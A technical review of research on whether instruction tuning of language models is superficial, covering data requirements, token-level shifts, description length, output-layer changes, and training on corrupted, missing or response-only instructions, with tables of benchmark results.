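In the base models, the direction that separated true positive statements from false ones ranked false negated statements above true ones. It seems to have represented whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not". After tuning, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly, especially in Apertus. The information existed before tuning, but tuning brought positive and negated statements closer to a shared representation of truth, a change that the first probe alone would have missed.

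Steering also affected the tuned and base models differently. Laubrock moved the activations at the last token in layer 21 along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. This shifted the tuned models' answers in the correct direction, by 0.36 nats in Apertus and 1.07 in OLMo 2, and by more than the control directions did. In the base models, the effect was not clearly different from that of the controls. Laubrock treats this only as a consistency check, because true and false statements will differ along any direction that the answer follows at the position where a model produces it. Steering there therefore partly repeats the finding that the tuned models answer correctly. Steering so close to the output can show which directions affect the answer, but not the layer in which tuning made the model start using them.

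## What it means to call instruction tuning superficial

Instruction tuning can reuse a model's existing attention heads and features and still change layers throughout the network. Whether that makes it superficial depends on what the word means, and researchers use it for four different claims:

- Tuning needs little data.
- Tuning changes few of the words a model writes.
- A short description captures what tuning adds.
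- Tuning changes only the final layers.

All four might be true of a simple habit, such as beginning every answer with "Sure!". But each can also be true when the other three are false, as these invented cases show:

| What the model learns | Few examples | Few words change | Short description | Only late layers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To recite three code books of a million random digits each, from one example per book | Yes | No | No | No |
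| To choose between "benign" and "malignant" in an otherwise unchanged medical report, from a million cases | No | Yes | No | No |
| To write every answer backwards, after a million examples | No | No | Yes | No |
| To give the phone numbers of a million people, stored in the last four layers | No | No | No | Yes |

Random digits can't be compressed, so describing the code books takes more than a megabyte. "Write every answer backwards" is a short description, however long the model took to learn it. But if the training data is small when measured in tokens, a fairly short description must exist, because the data and the code for training on it are together a description.

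A change to late layers can be substantial. In the phone number example, tuning changed only four layers, but the model learned a million facts that pretraining didn't teach it. A change to an early layer, meanwhile, can be trivial. Suppose tuning changes only layer 2, which now adds a signal that the conversation is British, and later layers respond by writing "colour" instead of "color". The activations change from layer 2 to the output, but the answers differ only in spelling.

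### How much data tuning needs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They reasoned that if post-training mainly teaches a model which formats to use, a small set of examples should be enough. They tested this by training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens, using only supervised training. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves.

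Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve helpfulness, as scored by ChatGPT. Better data helped, as did a few examples of a missing skill. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, the share of excellent replies in dialogue rose from 45% to 76%.

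This is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a usable assistant, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because other explanations also fit the result. Training went through the thousand examples several times and could adjust all 65 billion weights, so it could have extensively changed how the model processes requests.

Preference ratings have a further weakness, which Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, demonstrated directly. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The tasks were GSM8K, the school mathematics questions, and SubQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o judged which answers were better, using the prompt from the LIMA study:

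| | Tuned on LIMA data | Tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K answers preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| SubQA answers preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred answers from the model that was usually wrong, apparently because they read like a chatbot's. The judge's preferences did match accuracy on SubQA, so such ratings aren't always misleading, but they can't establish that a model reasons well.

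Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned several Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of a task. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ according to a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 10, for instance, every tenfold increase in data would multiply the score by $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26. Such a curve has diminishing returns but never levels off, although accuracy can't exceed 100%.

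They had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers to see what was improving. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. They note that a model's total mistakes tracked its reasoning errors more closely than its formatting errors, but the difference was small on mathematics ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93) and came from only four versions of the model. The continued fall in reasoning and arithmetic errors is therefore better evidence.

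These results rule out the idea that 1,000 general examples are enough for every task, but they don't show that the extra data taught the models to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may have learned to apply existing reasoning more effectively, and one of their tests is consistent with this. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. Before they gave either model any information about the events, the base model scored 8 on the direct questions, and a version tuned on multi-step reasoning scored 32. The tuning data contained nothing about the events, so the tuned model must have made better use of what it already had, or guessed better. Performance also improved less regularly with more data on instruction-following than on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions.

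### How many words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the words themselves. They let a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. Then they went through the answer one token at a time. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the part of the answer that the tuned model had already written, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. For an answer $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ to a question $q$, the rank is

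$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

They call a position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5 to 7% that Lin and colleagues report for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Two of the three tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, had only supervised tuning, so the low share isn't specific to training on human preferences.

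The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or set its tone, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", along with words used in refusals. Words that carried the requested facts were mostly unshifted. For example, when a user asked about a dog breed, the base model also ranked the answer "Chihuahua" first when given the tuned model's opening words. The two models' predictions differed most at the beginning of an answer and became more similar later.

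Lin and colleagues then tried to make base models behave like tuned ones without changing any weights. They gave the models a general description of an assistant and three carefully styled examples, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with the prompt and 2.90 with only a simple template; its chat version averaged 4.47. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, but say it may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that interact with their surroundings.

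### How a few words can decide an answer

The main objection to this method is that the base model never generates the answer itself. At each position, it predicts the next token from the tuned model's text so far. Take the cheese instruction, and suppose "Fromage" consists of the tokens "From" and "age". The base model is more likely to continue the worksheet, so "From" might be its tenth choice. Once "From" is in the text, "age" is almost certain. Only "From" counts as shifted, but it determines whether the output is an answer or another exercise.

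The same problem affects longer answers. If every token had an independent 77.7% chance of being the base model's top choice, the chance that the base model would write the first 20 tokens of the answer by itself would be

$$0.777^{20} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1%. The real figure may be even lower, because shifted tokens are more common at the beginning.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much tuning narrows these early choices. They use the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual predictions. For an answer of $N$ tokens with total entropy $H$, it is

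$$B = e^{H/N}$$

Overall, tuned models had a branching factor (the effective number of plausible next tokens) two to five times lower than that of base models. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2, which leaves almost no choice of next token.

Yang and colleagues suspected that a few stylistic words cause most of this narrowing. They tested this with a method from *Nudging* (2024), in which a base model writes the text but a small tuned model supplies a word whenever the base model's top choice falls below a set probability. Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied words to the base version of Llama 3 70B. Most of the insertions came early, and the larger model's branching factor then dropped. They take this as a sign that tuning steers a model towards continuations that pretraining had already made available.

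The experiment shows that a base model can continue like an assistant after a few words from the small tuned model. But the small model processes the question and all the text so far before it produces each word, so those few words may depend on the full instruction.

There is clearer evidence about the effect of a few words from reinforcement learning on mathematics, although this is a different kind of training from instruction tuning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base version of Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained this way, SimpleRL and DAPO. At more than 98% of positions in SimpleRL's answers, and more than 83% in DAPO's, the predictions were nearly the same as the base model's. The team then let one model write and took tokens from the other wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. They tested the results on AIME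 2024, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Model writing most of the answer | Source of the other tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few dozen tokens were enough to triple the base model's accuracy or to remove SimpleRL's advantage. Many of the substituted words looked interchangeable with the originals, so the share of changed words is a poor measure of how much better or worse the answers become. The results also fit the view that the base model has much of the necessary ability, since it wrote more than 90% of the successful answers. But as in the nudging experiment, the trained model had to process the text at every step to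 determine where to intervene.

The team found that supervised training changed predictions throughout the answer, at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. The low share of changed predictions that Lin and colleagues measured in two supervised chat models may therefore not extend to supervised training on other kinds of data.

### How long a description the change needs

Counting examples and counting words both leave open how much information tuning adds. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that addresses this. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that level. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

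$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program with access to the model. Solving 90% of a set of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably take a very long program, because it would have to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. With a good model, a short prompt might be enough. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that there are many useful tasks for which a program would have to be long without a pretrained model but can be short with one.

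Nobody can calculate the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. Some of their programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and train the model on them before it answers, and some contain the weights of a LoRA adapter. Software libraries don't count towards the length. The length of each program is an upper limit on the complexity, since a shorter program may exist.

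The programs were often very short. With OLMo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) reached 72.2% on GSM8K. A program of 151 kilobytes, almost 300 times as long, reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not do substantially better. The definition has to include a performance level because the program length needed depends so much on the target score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Their best GSM8K score with the pretrained OLMo 3 7B was 67.6%, using a program of about 625 kilobytes, and their best score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, was 68.5%, using a program of about 3 megabytes. The best GSM8K score with pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, required a program of 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved either model's scores, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues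 conclude that less than a kilobyte gives access to high performance.

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis if "superficial" means that post-training adds little information. If a 3-megabyte program can take pretrained OLMo 3 7B to its best IFEval score, then reaching that score requires at most 3 megabytes of information beyond what pretraining provided, and pretraining used terabytes of text. But the results also show that post-training had a large effect, because it reduced the program needed for strong performance from megabytes to about a kilobyte. Similarly, an index adds only a few pages and almost no facts to a large encyclopedia, but finding an article without it could take days.

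The size of the reduction is uncertain, partly because the post-training data for both models included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval. The 6.2 gigabyte figure is also probably far too high. Three billion 16-bit weights take up about 6 gigabytes, which suggests that the program contained a complete new copy of the model. A program that instead contained the training data and repeated the training could be much shorter.

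A description can be shorter still without the training being small. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced LoRA to a short vector $v$ that different layers can share:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma \Big( \sum_i v_i P_i \Big) V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original weights, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, so training changes only the numbers in $v$. With 13 of these numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning on all 7,500 GSM8K training problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers are a short description of the update, but finding them took thousands of problems, and they change weights throughout the network.

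Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training has to fit every word of the example solutions, including wording that doesn't matter, whereas reinforcement learning only has to make correct answers more likely. If they are right, the length of the description depends on the training method as well as on what the model needs to learn. The 15-point gain may also exaggerate the improvement in reasoning. In another table in the paper, which uses a different training set, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 numbers, so part of the larger gain could come from the prompt or the answer format. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the result can't show how short a description of instruction tuning itself could be.

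### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis often use "superficial" in different senses. Zhou and colleagues base their argument on the small amount of data, Lin and colleagues on the small number of changed words, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues on short descriptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also interpret the earlier arguments about data and prompts as different ways of finding such descriptions. Other supporters point to small changes in the weights, but the size of the changes alone is weak evidence because random changes of the same size can ruin a model.

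Raghavendra and colleagues also argue from data, but they take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring performance close to its maximum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can reach a high score with little added information and still need much more to reach its highest score. Both can be right about the same model. Llama 3 8B, for example, reached 46.5% accuracy after 1,000 mathematics examples, a large gain from little data, but it improved further with more examples.

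Supporters and critics still disagree about what counts as a new capability. If a base model could solve a problem with the right 500-byte prompt but usually fails without it, supporters can say the ability was already there, and critics can say a model that usually fails can't yet do the task. Task complexity makes this disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for tuning to count as superficial.

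None of these measures shows whether a model uses the meaning of an instruction. A model that learned to "do what the instruction says" would not be following instructions superficially, even though that change can be described very briefly. If the model instead memorised a long list of cues for choosing an answer format, its behaviour would be shallower but take much longer to describe.

### Whether late means shallow

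One definition of superficiality refers directly to depth. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count as superficial whatever a model can learn by changing only its output matrix. They kept all the layers of a base model fixed and added a correction $\Delta W$ to that matrix, so the scores for the next token became

$$(W + \Delta W)\, h$$

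where $h$ is the final vector. They trained the correction to match the predictions of the tuned model as closely as possible, then tested the result on four datasets. For Llama 2 7B, the scores were:

| Test | Base | Base with new output matrix | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% |
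| ToxiGen, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new matrix matched the chat version on the two safety tests and came close on TruthfulQA, but achieved only about half the improvement on mathematics. It also reproduced the tuned model's predictions almost perfectly for roughly the first ten tokens of an answer and less well after that. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial, but not the parts that require reasoning or combining information from the context. In one example, the model with the new matrix correctly worked out three costs of \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them to get \$894 instead of \$694.

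The output matrix receives information about the earlier tokens only through $h$. If changing this matrix alone produces a behaviour, the base model must already have computed the information that the behaviour needs. The safety results therefore support the superficial alignment hypothesis, though a model could also score zero on both safety tests by refusing every request. The improvement on the other tests makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because those tests contain a different kind of question.

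The reverse inference is less secure, because a change that requires more than a new output matrix can still be a matter of style. Answering in rhyme is purely stylistic, but the model may have to plan the end of a line several words ahead. Changing the output matrix can also involve a lot of numbers, about 131 million for a full correction in Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of OLMo 3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with the best ones they had found. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract.

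The result on mathematics also shows that a change to the network's last operation can alter what every layer computes from the second token of the answer onwards. The new matrix made Llama 2 7B write its solutions step by step. Each token it wrote became part of the input for the next one, so the unchanged layers could work on a smaller problem at each step. This probably explains much of the rise from 3.7% to 14.0%.

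Changes in early layers may still be superficial. Zhu and colleagues got a large Arena-Hard gain from training only the first layer, but the gain could be partly stylistic because the score depends on a judge's preferences. The judge in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment strongly preferred chatbot-style answers even when they were wrong. In *Represented but misread*, however, changes in early and middle layers altered models' judgments about what a text said or who had written it.

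## Training on corrupted or missing instructions

If instruction tuning teaches a model to use the content of instructions, damaging the instructions in the training data should remove much of the benefit. Researchers have tested this by removing instructions, shortening them or scrambling their words, while keeping the correct responses.

In most of these experiments, tuning still worked surprisingly well. One explanation is that tuned models hardly use instructions and score well because they have learned what answers look like. Another is that the base model had already learned to use instructions in pretraining, so the tuning data didn't have to teach it. Early results seemed to favour the first explanation, but later ones fit the second better.

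### Stripping instructions down to their labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, used NatInst-V2, a collection of more than 800 English tasks. Each task has a definition, which explains in plain language what to do, and some worked examples. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, and tested it on tasks it had not been trained on.

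They removed everything from the definitions except the permitted answers. For instance, the definition for a task of choosing which of two possible middle sentences makes a short story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks without fixed labels, such as writing a question about a paragraph, they deleted the whole definition.

Models trained and tested with stripped definitions scored almost as well as those trained and tested with full definitions. The result was similar for the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, another instruction-tuned model, which scored 60.7 with stripped prompts and 61.9 with the originals.

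In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with a "delusive" one, which had a wrong output in the right format. Models trained on delusive examples performed almost the same as those trained on correct examples when there were up to 50 training items per task, and slightly worse when there were 200. They conclude that much of the gain from instruction tuning may come from models learning superficial patterns, such as the output format.

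### How much guessing can achieve

To estimate what format alone is worth, they compared the tuned models with a baseline that picks one of the permitted labels at random. If there are $K$ tasks and task $k$ has $n_k$ equally likely labels, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k}$$

For four tasks with 2, 2, 3 and 4 labels, this is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.396$$

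so guessing scores 39.6% on average without any understanding of the tasks. Suppose a model guesses like this but gives a permitted label only 27% of the time. Its accuracy is then about 10.7%. If training raises that share to 97%, accuracy rises to 38.4%, although the model still knows nothing about the right answer.

Kung and Peng measured these format rates for T5 before tuning and after training on a single item per task. Over the same training, accuracy on the classification tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%. Random guessing scored 42.6%. (The paper's abstract seems to give the untuned model 30%, but that figure matches the gap between the untuned model and random guessing.) A model that guessed at random with these format rates would have improved from about 11.5% to 41.3%, so learning the format could explain nearly the whole improvement.

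Matching the guessing baseline doesn't prove that the model was guessing, however. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, which guessing can't explain. A model can also score below the baseline despite having some ability to choose the right label. T0 scored only 34.0% on these tasks because about a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, it scored 51.3%.

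### What the stripped instructions left in place

The models with stripped definitions still saw two correct worked examples with every item, and a person can often work out a task from two solved problems and a list of permitted answers. The models with delusive examples still had a definition. Neither experiment shows what happens when a model has no usable description of the task.

Kung and Peng later repeated the experiment with LLaMA 7B and with Alpaca, its instruction-tuned descendant, giving each one worked example. Rouge-L measures how much of a reference answer's word sequence appears in the model's answer:

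| Model and definitions | Classification accuracy | Text generation (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no tuning, full definitions | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| LLaMA, tuned and tested with full definitions | 59.2% | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, tuned and tested with stripped definitions | 56.6% | 45.8 |
| Alpaca, tested with full definitions | 45.1% | 44.4 |
| Alpaca, tested with stripped definitions | 41.7% | 34.8 |

LLaMA kept more than 90% of the improvement on both kinds of task when it was tuned with stripped definitions. But Alpaca, which had no extra training on these tasks, scored nearly ten points lower on text generation without the definitions. Alpaca therefore used the definitions, at least when a worked example and a list of labels were not enough.

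When Kung and Peng gave models wrong ("delusive") examples at test time, scores fell even for the model that had trained on such examples. Many of the largest losses were on analogies, such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". That model's instruction-tuning data gave it no reason to trust the relation in a worked example, so it probably learned to rely on it in pretraining.

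Kung and Peng acknowledge that base models may already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility they did not study. They also did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters or models trained with human feedback.

### Noisy instructions in larger models

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. They combined three datasets into about 123,000 training examples and damaged the instructions in six ways, including deleting, replacing, shuffling and misspelling words. Most of the methods affected about a quarter of an instruction's words. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary, undamaged test prompts. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

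| Test | Base model | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on noisy instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.8% | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| BBH | 78.3% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

Noise barely lowered scores, but clean tuning had raised them by only two to four points, so there was little improvement to lose. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.8% on MMLU both before and after clean tuning. All three tests included worked examples in the prompt, which help a base model recognise the task.

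TruthfulQA, which checks whether answers are both true and informative, is more useful here because tuning made a large difference. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.5%. After training on instructions with responses written by GPT-4, it scored 60.2%. When Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words within every training instruction, it scored 61.3%, so shuffling did not reduce the gain. Training on Dolly, a dataset with responses written by people, gave only 32.8% even with clean instructions. On this test, the dataset mattered far more than the word order of the instructions, perhaps because of the style of the responses.

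Still, a shuffled instruction contains all its original words, so one like "French sentence the into translate" is easy enough to understand. Alajrami and colleagues also didn't alter the text that the instruction referred to, so a model could often infer the task from that text and the response. They suggest that noise may even help by discouraging a model from relying on particular wordings, but the improvements were mostly too small to show this convincingly.

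The tests with noisy prompts are harder to interpret. On GSM8K, the base Llama 70B model scored 13.0% when a quarter of the prompts were noisy and 43.9% when all of them were. More noise shouldn't make mathematics easier, so the scores may exclude correct answers to clean prompts.

### Training on responses alone

Leaving out the instruction altogether is a much stricter test. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, did this with the 1,030 training examples from LIMA, the small dataset behind the superficial alignment hypothesis. For each response $y$, they minimised

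$$-\log p(y \mid \text{empty instruction})$$

In response tuning, the model is trained on many good responses without the questions they answer. At test time, it receives an ordinary instruction in the usual chat template.

A judge model then compared its answers with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The table also includes two further experiments, one that trained on a single task and one that used hand-written rules:

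| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Trained on responses alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Trained on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Trained on school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

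Response tuning performed nearly as well as ordinary instruction tuning. The response-tuned model can't be guessing in the way Kung and Peng identified, because a request for a travel plan has no short list of permitted answers. It has to use something in the instruction to produce a relevant reply, even though nothing in its tuning data connected instructions with replies.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models already rank suitable responses to an instruction above unsuitable ones, but give other kinds of text a higher probability than any response. Suppose that after the cheese instruction, a base model gives a weight of 0.1 to another translation exercise, 0.001 to "Fromage" and 0.000001 to "Canberra", the answer to a different question. If response tuning multiplies the weight of all answer-like text by a thousand, the weights become 0.1, 1 and 0.001. Among these three options,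 "Fromage" then has a probability of about 91%, though the model has learned nothing new about French.

To test this idea, they measured how often a model, given an instruction, assigned a higher probability to the correct response than to the response to another instruction chosen at random. Chance would be 50%. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning didn't improve this ability in either model. The test is fairly easy, though, since a random response usually concerns a different topic.

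Hewitt and colleagues also checked some simpler explanations. The words "user" and "assistant" in the template might have cued the model to follow instructions, but when they were replaced with "A" and "B", Llama's win rate fell only to 41.8%. Some responses begin by restating the question, which could indirectly teach the connection between instructions and responses. After the researchers rewrote the 99 responses that did so, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%. Llama 2's pretraining data might have included instruction data, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any.

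### What the missing instructions would have added

The gap between response tuning and ordinary tuning is small on general preference tests but easier to see when a request has several parts. An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently tried response tuning on four newer base models in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. On one dataset, human raters judged 91% of answers from response-tuned Llama 3.1 8B excellent, compared with 97% after ordinary tuning and 5% for the base model.

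They then used InFoBench, which breaks each instruction down into separate requirements and measures the share that an answer meets:

| Base model | No tuning | Responses alone | Instructions and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 60% | 68% |

Training on responses alone produced 80 to 90% of the improvement. The remaining improvement matters for precise requests. In one case, the user asked for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The model trained only on responses put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas, while the model trained on both instructions and responses followed the format exactly. So pairing instructions with responses seems to teach models to follow details more reliably.

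An and colleagues also added refusals to the training data without the harmful requests that had prompted them. After training on 500 refusals and 1,000 LIMA responses, Gemma 2 9B refused 79% of the unsafe requests in a test called XSTest, but only 20% of harmless requests with similar wording. If the model had learned only that refusals are common, it should have refused both kinds of request about equally often. After ordinary tuning, it refused 83% of the unsafe requests and 16% of the harmless ones. The response-tuned model had refused 35% of the unsafe requests when its training data contained no refusals.

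The model must therefore have distinguished many dangerous requests from harmless ones by itself. The method was less reliable with other models. Mistral 7B refused 41% of requests across four unsafe sets after training on the same mixture, compared with 69% after ordinary tuning.

The training text doesn't have to consist of answers. An and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 news excerpts that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational style. A judge gave the tuned model's answers an average of 3.24 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for the base model and 3.70 for the model trained on the LIMA responses. When asked how bees make honey, the news-trained model explained it.

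### Poems, recipes and chess games

If tuning only taught a model which kind of text to produce, a model trained on poems should answer everything with a poem. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training each model on a single narrow task, this time keeping the instructions, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title.

Models trained on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. Some of the other models' answers showed traces of their training data. Models trained on recipes could begin an answer with a hyphen, like a list of ingredients, and models trained on mathematics often ended an unrelated answer with four hash signs and a number, as GSM8K solutions do. The closer a request was to a school mathematics problem, the more the answer resembled a GSM8K solution.

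Only chess training failed completely. The model answered almost every request with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues think the very predictable openings may be partly responsible. A model that has learned to start nearly every response with the same few tokens has little chance of starting an ordinary answer.

These results are weaker evidence of an existing ability than the response-tuning results. The poem data still pairs requests with text that fulfils them, so the model could have learned a general rule about responding to requests. The win rates were also much lower. But a dataset of 571 poems can't have taught the model how to explain the names of the US states, or what a good explanation looks like.

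### Three rules instead of training

Hewitt and colleagues then left the weights of Llama 2 7B unchanged and adjusted its predictions with rules they had written by hand. If $r(w, x)$ is the total score that the rules give to a token $w$ after the text $x$, the new probability is

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x) \, e^{r(w, x)}$$

The rules do three things:

- They make the token that ends the answer more likely as the answer gets longer. After 100 tokens its score is 6, which multiplies its weight by about 400.
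- They change the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. "I" loses 5 points, for example, which divides its weight by about 150, because the base model often used it to begin an unnecessary refusal.
- They subtract 1.5 points from every token that has already appeared, which cuts its weight to less than a quarter.

With these rules, the win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of the three lowered it, to 10.4% without the rule for ending answers, 14.3% without the penalty for repetition, and 16.3% without the 15 fixed changes. A few fixed adjustments were therefore enough for a noticeable improvement. Lin and colleagues had found that tuning changes relatively few tokens, but their finding had left open the possibility that deciding which ones to change requires a sophisticated model.

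The rules contain no information about what a request means, but they depend partly on its wording. The paper describes a penalty only on words in the response, while the published code also penalises words from the instruction. This additional penalty discourages the model from repeating the request but provides no guidance on how to respond.

A win rate of 24.4% is still far below response tuning's 43.3%. Hewitt and colleagues say only one of the three sample answers they print is really good. Part of the improvement may come from ending answers in time and avoiding repetition, since a base model that rambles will lose most comparisons even if it interpreted the question correctly.

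### What tuning teaches and what the tuned model can do

Kung and Peng's title asks whether models really learn to follow instructions, but a model can follow instructions without having learned to do so during tuning. Response tuning trains Llama 2 on answers without the instructions, so it teaches only what answers look like, which is superficial by most definitions. The resulting model can still write a relevant answer to a question it has never seen. Evidence that the training was superficial therefore isn't evidence that the model follows instructions only superficially.

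These experiments also don't show that the existing ability is deep. A base model may have learned from web pages that text about bees tends to follow a question about bees, and matching topics would be enough for many of the test questions. Topic matching is a weaker explanation for the refusals and the multi-part requests in InFoBench, but a model could still handle some of them using other cues it learned in pretraining. Response tuning would preserve those shortcuts along with any real understanding.

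This explanation also applies only to connections that the base model has already made. In Zhou's experiment with invented codes, training on the answers alone could not have taught the models which format "DAX" stood for. In Laubrock's experiment, OLMo 2 likewise needed correctly labelled examples to learn to identify AI-written news. Ordinary chat data mostly contains familiar requests for explanations, lists and advice, which may be why removing the instructions from it does so little damage.

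## Testing whether tuned models respond to what an instruction means

Because a model can learn to answer requests without any instructions in its training data, researchers have to test how the tuned model responds when the instruction changes. A good test checks three things:

- **The answer changes when the meaning changes.** "Name three cheeses made in France" and "Name three cheeses not made in France" differ by one word, but no answer is right for both.
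- **The answer stays acceptable when only the wording changes.** "Use at most two sentences" and "Don't write more than two sentences" set the same limit.
- **Both still hold for new kinds of instruction.** A model that has practised length limits and required keywords should also manage "write two statements for every question".

A model needs to pass all three tests. One that replies "Brie, Camembert and Roquefort" to anything about cheese is stable under rewording, but it ignores what the instruction asks. One that has learned to react to the word "not" may fail when the instruction says "avoid" instead.

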